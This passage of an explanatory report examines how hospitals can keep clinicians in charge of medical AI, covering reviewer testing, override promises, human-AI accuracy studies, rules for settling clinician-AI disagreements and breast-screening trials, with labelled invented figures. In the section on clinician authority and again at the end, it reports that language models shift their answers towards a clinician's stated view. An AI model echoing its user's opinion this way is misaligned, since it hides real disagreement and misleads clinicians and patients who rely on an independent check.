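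Planted errors may also be too easy to catch. The clinician in the worked example caught only 3 of the AI's 10 misses (30%), and reviewers could do as badly in practice even after catching 80% of planted errors. The patients an AI misses are often the ones with faint or unusual signs, which clinicians also find hard to spot. Errors the AI made in its silent trial are therefore better test material than invented ones.

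Simulating the clinicians as well can't replace this test, though it would be cheaper. In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) built a system in which software simulates psychologists who accept, change or defer an AI's diagnosis, and ran it 480,000 times on data from 276 interviews. Adding a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's diagnoses by 23%. A simulation like this can expose broken buttons and missing records before any clinician spends time on the system. But the researchers programmed how readily the simulated psychologists accept advice, so a hospital can't use the result to predict how vigilant its own staff will be. A higher acceptance rate is also an improvement only if the AI's diagnoses are correct.

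A hospital that hasn't settled on a form of review can use the same files to choose one. It could randomly assign half of its reviewers to judge each file before seeing the AI's output and the other half to see the output first, then compare the two groups on errors caught, correct outputs rejected and minutes spent per file.

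## Deciding when the clinician should have the last word

A reviewer who catches an error protects the patient only if their judgement then takes effect. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites interviews in which clinicians called the ability to override AI a non-negotiable safety feature. A hospital's promise that "AI will not override clinical judgement" could mean any of four things.

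| Promise | In the invented screening programme | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic action | A flag doesn't book a biopsy until a clinician orders one | Look for bookings and letters that no clinician approved |
| No removal of options | A clinician can refer someone the AI cleared and clear someone it flagged | Try both on a test file |
| No penalty for departing from the AI | Clearing a flagged person takes no more effort than accepting the flag, and doesn't count against the clinician | Time both actions and read the appraisal rules |
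| No denial of care by algorithm | Nobody loses a test, a treatment or the insurance cover for it because of a score alone | Take a sample of refusals and find out who decided, and on what evidence |

A hospital can keep one of these promises and break another. If an insurer's software denies payment for a biopsy, the clinician's judgement remains in the notes, but the patient doesn't get the biopsy.

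The Kenyan tool is a fairly clear case of advice that stays advice, because the clinical officers chose what to adopt, according to epocrates.

### How advice turns into an override

Software that only advises can still override the clinician in practice, depending on how the hospital sets up its workflow. Suppose the invented programme pre-ticks the biopsy order for every patient the AI flags. The clinician can untick it, but on a busy day the order goes through unless somebody objects.

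Paperwork can have the same effect. The clinician in the earlier example, who reviewed all 10,000 people, removed 305 of the AI's flags. If accepting a flag takes one click and removing it takes five minutes of written explanation, those removals would take about 25 hours. An employer's protocol could also set a target, such as agreeing with the AI in 98% of cases. That would allow only 200 disagreements in 10,000 cases, and this clinician disagreed with the AI 308 times.

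The delay that a queue adds to a clinician's decision is easier to overlook. After the clinician's review, 283 people need a biopsy. If the programme does 20 a week in order of AI score, highest first, the last people wait about 14 weeks. The three ill people whom the AI cleared and the clinician added have the lowest scores, so they have their biopsies last, about three months after the clinician's decision.

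Lack of time can undo all four promises. A clinician with ten hours to check 585 flagged files has about a minute for each. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues warn in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) that time pressure and mental load undermine physicians' oversight of AI.

A hospital can look for these problems by comparing cases where the clinician disagreed with the AI to cases where the two agreed. It should check how long each decision took, whether staff carried it out and how long the patient then waited. The experiments described below can't show how common these problems are, because they measured only the answers clinicians gave, not what happened afterwards.

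### Why clinicians should have authority

The clinician may know something that isn't in the record. For example, an AI might flag a man partly because he has lost weight, when he has just told the clinician that he is on a diet. This is a good reason to give the AI the missing fact, but the clinician needs the last word only if the AI can't use that fact properly. It may not be able to. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that language models shift towards the clinician's view once they see it, so a corrected AI may just repeat the clinician's opinion.

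Patients' wishes matter too. An 85-year-old may refuse a biopsy that both the AI and most clinicians would recommend. That decision belongs to the patient, and the clinician's job is to ask what the patient wants and act on the answer. A clinician who never asks has no more right than the software to make the final decision.

Another reason to give the clinician the last word is accountability. Somebody has to explain the decision to the patient and answer for it if it goes wrong, which is fair only if that person could have changed it. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to take responsibility for every output they review. But this argument concerns fairness to clinicians and doesn't show that patients are safer when clinicians have the final say. A hospital or supplier could also accept the responsibility instead, as far as the law allows.

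The last argument is that a software fault, such as a faulty update, can harm patients everywhere the software runs, whereas one clinician's bad habit harms only that clinician's patients. In a mild example, the AI for children's kidneys flagged every image because of a file format.

Giving the clinician the last word only partly protects patients against such faults. Suppose an update halves the AI's sensitivity in the invented programme, so that it finds 45 ill people instead of 90. If the clinician still catches three in ten of its misses and wrongly clears one in 18 of the ill people it flags, the programme finds about 59, compared with 80 for a clinician working without AI. In practice the clinician would probably do better than this, because some of the new misses would be easy to spot. Still, the protection comes mostly from judging patients independently, and a clinician who leans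 on the AI does not do that, even with the authority to overrule it.

### The argument that doctors will make AI worse

In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI alone will probably give better care than physicians in the parts of medicine that consist of thinking, whether or not the physicians use AI. The essay's opening, reproduced in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, lists five tasks at which they say AI already rivals or outperforms doctors: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who corrects it will probably make its performance worse.

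Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives two reasons why clinicians may be wrong to overrule AI. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are, and highly trained experts do this most. Physicians who rely on AI may also lose skill, which would make their corrections worse over time.

Some of the evidence makes AI look better than it is. In one comparison, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them also have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

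Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, replied by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Going by the surveys, most people wouldn't. But Whyte was asking what patients want, which doesn't address the essay's question of whether a doctor's corrections help them.

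### What happens when people and AI work together

The essay relies on a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. To combine very different tests, the researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone.

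The result depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these experiments are a fairly direct test of giving people the last word.

In one pair of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55% on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves, which fits both results.

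A newer analysis covers only generative AI, such as language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the agents' errors may remain.

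Both analyses use a tough comparator: the higher of the clinicians' and the AI's measured scores. A hospital can't always tell in advance which will do better, and the higher score is partly due to luck.

The best-known result in medicine comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 50 physicians in which access to GPT-4 made little difference to their scores. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the same six cases, three times each. Its median score was 92%, compared with 76% for the physicians who could consult it.

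That gap doesn't show that the physicians overrode good advice. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4, while the physicians wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used such a model at most once. The size of the AI's lead over unaided physicians is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. Goh and colleagues suggested several reasons why physicians gained so little, but Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of them.

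Later trials found larger gains. Everett and colleagues customized GPT-4 to compare its opinion with the physician's and point out where they differed. They report that when physicians saw this comparison after giving their own answers, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The table lists these trials alongside the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, for which the AI's score was calculated from published counts.

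| Average or median score | Physician alone | AI alone | Physician with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, written cases, 2024 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Custom GPT-4, written cases, 2025 | 75% | 87% | 82% or 85%, depending on who goes first |
| Llama 4 with sources, dermatology questions, 2026 | 71% | 87.5% | 83% |

Physicians using AI never did better than the AI alone in these studies, but they came much closer in the later two. In the 2025 trial, the remaining gap could be due to chance, and the AI's score came from only 30 answers.

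Wu and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, with 101 American physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians did better with the AI than without it but still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good advice from GPT-5.4. They also had good ideas that were missing from its advice. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual answers and the AI's.

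The scoring probably exaggerates the AI's lead. It penalised plans for leaving out recommended actions, including advice to the patient and follow-up visits, and often counted implied actions as missing. A busy doctor who writes "treat and review" loses points to a model that spells everything out. The researchers also used eight language models to draw up the list of possible actions, which specialists then rated.

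### Written cases and real patients

All these trials used written cases or questions, which make AI look better than it would with real patients. Partly for this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify AI diagnosis without a physician.

Tests on real hospital records come a little closer to practice. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran software on the records of 546 past emergency admissions. The software chose which examinations and test results to look at, and diagnosed 86.5% of the cases correctly. In an earlier study, four physicians correctly diagnosed 77.6% of a related sample. After adjustment for the mix of diseases, the software's accuracy was 84.6%.

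The software could only retrieve results that hospital staff had produced, so it depended on them to have ordered the right tests. It also chose among diagnoses for patients the researchers had selected because they had one of 12 diseases. Emergency doctors more often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, as Narang (2026) points out about a similar study in which a language model gave second opinions on emergency cases.

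*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failed in the Kenyan trial for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, which leaves room for a modest benefit or none. Sumant Ranji, a physician and one of Wu's co-authors, uses this trial to answer the JAMA essay in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Better treatment plans had no clear effect on patients, and Ranji says medicine has learned over decades that better scores on such measures don't necessarily mean better care.

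His point weakens the case for using AI alone without strengthening the case for giving clinicians the last word. The Kenyan trial had no group in which the AI's advice took effect automatically, so nobody knows whether the officers helped or harmed patients by rejecting it. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that researchers should compare physicians who have AI with physicians who don't, because that is the choice clinics face. This comparison is enough for deciding whether to buy the software, but finding out who should prevail when physician and AI disagree requires a third group in which the AI's advice takes effect automatically.

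### The condition for giving clinicians the last word

Giving the clinician the last word helps only if, when the clinician and the AI disagree, following the clinician causes less expected harm than following the AI. Expected harm is the likelihood of each mistake multiplied by its severity.

Overall accuracy doesn't settle who should have the last word. A clinician who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on its answers by accepting them most of the time and overriding them only with good reason, if they choose those cases well. Comparing overall accuracy is enough only if the clinician judges independently and never defers to the AI. On a yes-or-no question, whichever of the two is more accurate overall is then right in more of their disagreements, and when they agree, it makes no difference who decides.

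The dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues didn't judge well enough when to overrule the AI. In 219 decisions, either the dermatologist's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. The AI was right in 171 of them and the dermatologist in 48. After seeing the AI's answer, the dermatologists were right in 141, compared with 48 if they had always ignored the AI and 171 if they had always accepted its answer. They correctly rejected a wrong AI answer 31 times and failed to adopt a right one 61 times.

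These were multiple-choice questions from public collections, which the model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions about newer cases, Llama 4 with sources got only 62% right. The two formats aren't comparable, but the AI's advantage could be much smaller with real patients.

Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the invented programme, the clinician who reviews everyone is right about 303 of the 308 people on whom the clinician and the AI disagree. But the review leads to one more missed illness for every 150 false alarms it avoids, so giving the clinician the last word is better only if missing one illness does less harm than 150 false alarms.

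Considering additions to the AI's list separately from removals gives a more useful answer. The three people the clinician wants to add are all ill, so the programme should always follow the clinician on additions. Of the 305 people the clinician wants to remove, 5 are ill and 300 are healthy, so following the clinician on removals is better only if a missed illness does less harm than 60 false alarms. The programme could therefore let clinicians add people to the list but not remove them. The table shows the total harm under each rule, counted in false alarms.

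| One missed illness is as bad as | AI always stands | Clinician has the last word | Clinician can add but not remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false alarms | 695 | **435** | 635 |
| 100 false alarms | 1,495 | 1,395 | **1,195** |
| 200 false alarms | 2,495 | 2,595 | **1,895** |

If one missed illness counts as much as 100 false alarms, giving the clinician the last word works better than leaving the decision to the AI, but the one-way rule works better than either. That rule breaks the promise not to remove clinicians' options, though a flagged patient could still refuse the biopsy. A hospital that wants to keep the promise should know roughly how much worse its results would be without the rule.

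Real figures would be much less certain. The calculation depends on only eight ill people. If the clinician had added five of them and wrongly removed three, giving the clinician the last word would be better than following the AI, however bad a missed illness is. A hospital would need to collect disagreements for a long time, or from several sites, and find out which of the people its clinicians removed were ill. It should also do this separately for different kinds of case, since clinicians may be right to depart from the AI only when they have information it lacks.

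### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

If clinicians are poor at judging when to trust AI, a hospital could stop asking them to do so case by case. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI should do only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better. Only three of their 106 experiments had divided the work in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 over the better of the human or the AI alone could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work had better results. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

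Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, proposes dividing patients between AI and clinicians. His team had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on the area under the curve, but seeing its output didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. This is the opposite of automation bias, so we can't assume that clinicians always err in the same direction. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when it was itself unsure. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar would therefore have the AI read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its output only when they were in doubt.

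This works only if the AI is more accurate when it is more confident, as it was in the test by Bao and colleagues. The software got 98.5% right in the half of admissions where it was most confident, which leaves about three in four right in the other half.

Suppose the AI in the invented programme clears 6,000 people with high confidence, two of whom are ill, and a clinician reads the other 4,000 files without its help. With the usual sensitivity and specificity, the clinician finds 78 of the remaining 98 ill people and raises 156 false alarms. If the clinician had read all 10,000 files, they would have found 80 ill people and raised 396 false alarms. The clinician therefore reads 60% fewer files and misses two more ill people. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the 4,000 files would include most of the difficult cases, but the clinician could use some of the saved time to read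 those cases more carefully.

eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports Whyte's objection that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. The objection is strongest when the tasks depend on each other. While taking a patient's history, a doctor also decides what to examine next and may learn what the patient is afraid of. The objection is weaker for reading mammograms, which health services already separate from the rest of care.

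Bao and colleagues traced each of the four mistakes their software made with high confidence to a single imaging report. If patients were divided between the AI and clinicians, nobody would catch such a mistake, because the clinicians would be seeing other patients. The AI would act autonomously for its share of patients, which few people say they want.

There is also some evidence that clinicians and AI do better working side by side. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians who weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams in which the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. Handing over a case isn't quite the same as dividing patients between clinicians and AI, so this finding doesn't rule out Rajpurkar's proposal.

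A hospital can test the division in a silent trial before any patient depends on it. Clinicians would still read every file, and the hospital would count how many ill people the clinicians found among those the AI would have cleared on its own.

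## Deciding what happens when the AI and the clinician disagree

Unless a hospital divides its patients between clinicians and AI, both will assess the same patients and sometimes disagree. Giving the clinician the final say determines who decides, but not whether anyone must review the case again first. Under that rule, a clinician could reject an AI's flag in two seconds or order another test before deciding.

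### Following the doctor or checking again

When surveys ask whose opinion should prevail, most people choose the doctor's. *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* (Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 229 patients who were about to have a CT or MRI scan at a hospital in Cologne. If the AI and a physician disagreed about a diagnosis, 66.8% would follow the physician and 2.6% the AI, while 24.5% were undecided and the rest didn't answer. The abstract reports 96.2% for the physician because it counts only patients who chose one or the other. Counted the same way, 94.8% would follow the physician if the disagreement were about treatment. This is a little surprising, because the same patients rated AI above physicians at planning treatment according to the latest science.

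Medical students lean the same way. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, McLennan, Meyer and colleagues (2022) asked 844 students in Munich what should happen if a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagreed about a treatment. Most (82.5%) agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail, 8.4% that the algorithm's should, and 30.5% that the patient should choose. The shares total more than 100% because students rated each statement separately. The sample is unusually complete because almost everyone in the class took part, but the students had only just started their degree and their median age was 19.

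Neither survey offered "check again" as an answer. The 48 American dermatology patients in the early synthesis could answer in their own words, and 32 (67%) said they would seek a biopsy. The sample is small, and a biopsy resolves doubt about a mole more easily than most tests do for other illnesses. Still, some of the people in Cologne who ticked "physician" may have assumed that the physician would order another test.

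A hospital can combine the rules "follow the doctor" and "check again" by having the clinician order a check and then decide.

*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) suggests that people want an immediate check even when their doctor doesn't. In the experiment, 1,606 US adults imagined that a lung cancer screening had found a small nodule. Each person read one of four randomly assigned versions of the results, then chose between a repeat scan in six months and a more detailed scan immediately.

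| Advice in the results | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Share who chose what the radiologist advised |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist says wait, no AI | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI both say wait | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist says scan now, AI says wait | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist says wait, AI says scan now | 4.01 | 47.9% |

When the AI and the radiologist both advised waiting, about 37% of participants still chose an immediate scan. This rose to 52% when only the AI advised the scan and 64.5% when only the radiologist did. The radiologist's advice therefore swayed nearly twice as many people as the AI's (28 in 100 compared with 15). But when only the AI advised the scan, just over half of people went against the radiologist, and that group rated the radiologist lower, at 6.8 out of 10 compared with about 7.5 in the other groups.

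People's general attitude to medicine explains part of this. About 40% of participants usually wanted everything possible done, and they were especially critical of a radiologist who advised less testing than the AI. The 19% who preferred to do only what was necessary disliked a radiologist who advised more testing than the AI, but didn't clearly favour one who advised less. Participants didn't have to pay for the scan or undergo it, so real patients might be less keen to have one.

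The results give radiologists a reason to order scans they think unnecessary, since patients rate them lower only for doing less than the AI advised. A hospital could reduce that pressure by telling patients beforehand how it handles disagreements. Agreement is unlikely to reassure patients much, since participants who read that the AI agreed with the radiologist were no more confident in the radiologist than those who read nothing about AI.

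### The argument for a second human opinion

The best-known proposal for handling disagreements is the "rule of disagreement", which the philosophers Kempt and Nagel (2021) set out in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. The physician diagnoses the patient, and then the AI does. If the AI confirms the physician's diagnosis, the physician goes ahead, but if it contradicts it, another physician must give an opinion.

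Kempt and Nagel start from how physicians treat each other's opinions. Two physicians who have seen the same evidence are equals, so when one disagrees, the other should become less confident and needs a good reason to go ahead regardless. Usually they resolve the disagreement by explaining their reasoning to each other. Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI can't take part in such an exchange. Software can show which features of a case influenced its output, but the physician has to work out what those features mean medically, so any reasons are the physician's own. A physician who disagrees with the AI therefore can't settle the matter by reasoning with it, and can't responsibly adopt an output that nobody can explain or answer for.

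Kempt and Nagel compare this to asking a colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They say the first physician shouldn't simply adopt the diagnosis, however good the colleague's record was. Most physicians would probably agree, but would also take the warning seriously and look again. The comparison supports doing a further check more clearly than it supports consulting a second physician, because a scan or a blood test might settle the question better.

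The argument also predates chatbots that write out their reasoning and reply to objections. A physician can now have something like an exchange of reasons with an AI, but recent experiments give grounds to doubt that this brings the two closer to the truth.

Kempt and Nagel concede in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) that physicians might let the AI go first and fit their own diagnosis to its answer. To prevent this, they suggest appealing to professional ethics and using software that responds only after the physician has entered a diagnosis. The software is the better safeguard, because a hospital can check whether it works. They also accept that the rule gives up some of the time AI could save, and that it shouldn't apply where no doctor is available, since care from an AI may be better than no care.

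A hospital that wants to adopt the rule has to decide what counts as a contradiction and what effect the second physician's opinion has. A contradiction is clear when the AI either flags a patient or doesn't, but a language model may list five possible diagnoses, three of which are also on the clinician's list. A workable definition would be that the AI contradicts the clinician when its answer, if correct, would change what happens to the patient next. Kempt and Nagel describe the second opinion as breaking the tie, which would let a second physician who sides with the AI overrule the first, but they also leave the final diagnosis to the physician in charge.

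### Objections to the rule

In *AI decision-support*, Luxton (2022) reads the proposal as a way to keep physicians in charge even as AI becomes more autonomous. In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. A physician and an AI can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, so a physician who can't see how the AI reached its conclusion doesn't know whether it has confirmed anything. If disagreement requires a second physician, so does agreement, which means a second physician would have to look at every case and AI would make diagnosis slower.

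Jongsma and Sand consider this a substantial reason to reject the rule, and would rather make AI easier to interpret and train physicians to watch for declining accuracy and poor data. They are right that agreement can mislead. In the experiment with pathologists, an AI that matched their mistaken estimates made the mistakes worse. But a hospital has a limited number of second physicians, and it can send them where errors are most common even though agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The hospital can measure how much rarer errors are among agreed cases.

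In a later paper with Giorgia Pozzi, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, the same two critics question the search for a single rule (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026). They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI that is as reliable as the doctors recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding after bad experiences with these drugs. Research on small clots is mixed, and guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

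Pozzi and colleagues argue that none of the usual rules for handling a disagreement is satisfactory, whether the clinician defers to the AI, overrules it or asks a colleague. Both the AI and the clinician may be partly right, because the AI can compare the patient with many similar ones and the clinician can hear what the patient is worried about.

In their example, unlike that of a missed tumour, the doctor and the AI agree on the facts. Both conclude that there is a clot, and another scan would only confirm it. They disagree about which of two risks to take, and the patient has more right to make that choice than a second doctor does. A hospital's protocol could therefore ask clinicians to record whether a disagreement is about a fact or about what to do. A disagreement about a fact would lead to a further check, and one about what to do would lead to a conversation with the patient. Some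 cases will involve both, but a protocol that said only "it depends on the context" would be hard for a night-shift doctor to follow and even harder for an inspector to test.

### What each rule finds in the screening example

Suppose that in the invented programme, the AI and the clinician each judge all 10,000 people without seeing the other's answer. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the clinician is no more likely to miss an ill person the AI missed than one it found. The AI flags 90 of the 100 ill people, and the clinician flags 80% of those 90, which makes 72. The same method gives the other figures:

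| Invented figures | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 72 | 20 | 92 |
| Only the AI flags | 18 | 475 | 493 |
| Only the clinician flags | 8 | 376 | 384 |
| Neither flags | 2 | 9,029 | 9,031 |

The AI and the clinician disagree about 877 people (493 + 384), far more than the 308 in the earlier example, where the clinician could see the AI's results.

These figures give a partial answer to Jongsma and Sand. When the AI and the clinician both clear someone, they are wrong about once in 4,500 cases. Extending the second opinion to every agreed case would take 9,123 more checks and find at most two more ill people. But of the 92 cases they both flag, 20 are false alarms. Reviewing those 92 files again before anyone has a biopsy would take little time and could spare most of the 20 people the procedure.

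The next table compares rules for resolving the disagreements. The second clinician is as accurate as the first, and their errors are independent. The perfect test shows the most any check could achieve. False alarms are healthy people referred for a biopsy.

| Rule | Further checks | Ill people found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician always prevails | 0 | 80 | 396 |
| The AI always prevails | 0 | 90 | 495 |
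| A flag from either is enough | 0 | 98 | 871 |
| A second clinician settles every disagreement | 877 | 93 | 54 |
| A second clinician checks the AI's lone flags | 493 | 94 | 415 |
| A perfect test for every disagreement | 877 | 98 | 20 |
| A perfect test for the AI's lone flags | 493 | 98 | 396 |

Giving a perfect test to everyone on whom the AI and the clinician disagree finds 98 ill people, compared with 80 if the clinician always prevails. Testing only the people whom the AI alone flags also finds 98, because the 8 ill people whom only the clinician flags go for a biopsy anyway. That takes 493 tests to find 18 more ill people, or about 27 tests for each.

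Checking the 384 cases that only the clinician flagged finds no further illness, but it spares 376 healthy people a biopsy. A programme short of staff might start with the cases that only the AI flagged if it mainly wants to find more illness, or with those that only the clinician flagged if it mainly wants fewer needless biopsies.

Whether doing 27 checks per extra case is worthwhile depends on the check. If it is a biopsy, as the dermatology patients wanted, the rule amounts to acting whenever either the AI or the clinician flags a patient, and about 26 healthy people have a needless biopsy for each extra illness found. If a second clinician reads the file instead, the programme finds about 14 more ill people and raises only 19 more false alarms, with 5% more reading. A hospital willing to accept up to 20 false alarms for each extra illness found should reject the biopsy rule but readily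 accept the second reading.

Having a second clinician check only the cases that the AI alone flagged finds 94 ill people, compared with 93 when the second clinician settles every disagreement. Settling every disagreement finds slightly fewer because the second clinician will sometimes clear an ill person whom the first rightly flagged. But it avoids so many false alarms that most hospitals would probably still prefer it.

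The programme could also use the AI's confidence to choose which disagreements to check. Suppose 200 of the 493 lone flags have high scores, and these include 14 of the 18 ill people. Checking only those 200 would take about 14 checks to find each extra case. Checking the other 293 would find four more people, at about 73 checks each. As with dividing patients by confidence, the programme should first confirm in a silent trial that people with high scores are more likely to be ill.

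Whichever rule the hospital chooses, it should record the reason whenever a clinician dismisses a flag without a check, partly because the clinician may have to defend that decision in court.

### When both make the same mistakes

It is probably too optimistic to assume that the AI and the clinician make errors independently. Tumours that barely show up on a scan are hard for both to detect, and an AI trained on clinicians' diagnoses may have learned to miss the same cases they do. If both wrongly clear a patient, there is no disagreement to trigger a further check.

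In each row of the next table, the AI still misses 10 ill people and the clinician still misses 20. The rows differ only in how many ill people both miss, and false alarms remain independent.

| Ill people both miss | Ill people only the AI flags | Found if a perfect test checks the AI's lone flags | Checks per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (independent errors) | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| 6 | 14 | 94 | 35 |
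| 10 (the most possible) | 10 | 90 | 49 |

With complete overlap, the gain falls from 18 people to 10, and each extra case takes nearly twice as many checks. The AI and the clinician are as accurate as before, so a hospital can't tell from a supplier's sensitivity and specificity figures how much it would gain from checking disagreements.

Second clinicians have the same problem. The first clinician missed these 18 people, presumably because many of them were hard to spot. If the second clinician recognises only half of them instead of 80%, the programme finds 9 of the 18. A different kind of test, such as an ultrasound after a mammogram, is less likely to miss the same people than a second clinician looking at the same image.

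Shared misses are difficult to count because neither the AI nor the clinician flags them. A programme that fully examined 1,000 people whom both had cleared would find, on average, 0.2 ill people if errors were independent and 1.1 if they overlapped completely, so it would probably find no one or one person either way. Waiting to see who falls ill, as MASAI did, works better, although some cancers that appear between screening rounds have grown since the screening and were not visible then.

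### How breast-screening programmes settle disagreements

Long before AI, breast-screening programmes usually settled disagreements between radiologists at a consensus conference. AI can be added to this arrangement as another reader, as a warning system, or as a way to decide who gets a second reading.

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study used AI as another reader for about 55,600 women. The two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the AI found 261, and all three found 269. Adding the AI to two radiologists therefore raised the number of cancers found by about 8%, well short of the invented programme's gain from 80 to 98. The second radiologist had already caught some of the cancers the first one missed, which left fewer for the AI to find. For a programme short of staff, it is more useful to compare two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI.

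In Germany, the PRAIM study covered 463,094 women in the national screening programme, again with two radiologists for each mammogram. If a radiologist was about to clear a mammogram that the AI software rated as highly suspicious, an alert appeared and pointed to the suspicious area. The radiologist then looked again and could dismiss the alert. Having radiologists recheck their own decisions is quicker than finding a colleague but less independent.

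The alert appeared for about 1.5% of the women screened with AI, and radiologists accepted roughly a quarter of the alerts. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than three recalls for each cancer. The other radiologist might have found some of those cancers anyway. Overall, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it. It also recalled slightly fewer of the women screened with AI (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3).

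Radiologists in PRAIM chose for themselves when to use the software, so the trial was not randomised. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups but may not have captured all of them. The recall figures also don't show how many of the dismissed alerts were right. A hospital with a similar alarm should follow up patients whose alerts were dismissed, because a second person might have helped in those cases.

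MASAI did randomise, but it assigned second readers by AI score, whether or not the AI and the first radiologist disagreed. A high-scoring mammogram got a second reader even if the first radiologist also found it suspicious, and a low-scoring one got a single reader whatever that reader thought. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the images, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from assigning second readers this way.

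In all three arrangements, radiologists decided whether to recall a woman, and the AI could prompt a further check. This is good evidence for combining the clinician's final say with further checks, at least in breast screening. But none of the studies randomly assigned disagreements to different rules, so they can't show whether a conference, a second look by the same radiologist or another scan works best.

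### Warnings for a clinician working alone

Kenyan clinical officers usually have no colleague nearby to give a second opinion. When the AI tool at Penda Health disagrees with them, it warns them but leaves the decision to them. Officers must open a red alert before they can continue, but they may then keep their original plan.

In the earlier study at these clinics, about 20% of visits ended with a red alert still in place when clinicians could see the alerts, compared with about 40% when the software ran silently. Clinicians evidently changed many decisions after a warning. But the same software judged the final notes, so these figures measure agreement with the AI. A clinician could clear a red alert by correcting a dangerous prescription or by writing down an examination that the note had left out. Independent physicians also found fewer errors in the same study, which is better evidence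 that care improved, but the later randomised trial found no clear effect on patients' recovery.

If one visit in five ends in a red alert that the clinician has seen and rejected, those visits are an obvious place for a further check. A doctor at another clinic could review them by phone or the same evening. Reviewing 20% of visits would be a lot of work, so the clinics would first have to find out which kinds of red alert are usually right. Kempt and Nagel's exception for places without doctors wouldn't quite apply, because Penda has a clinician on site and lacks only a second one.

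### When the clinician's opinion changes the AI's answer

All of these rules depend on someone noticing the disagreement. With language models, a disagreement can go unnoticed because the model's answer shifts towards the clinician's.

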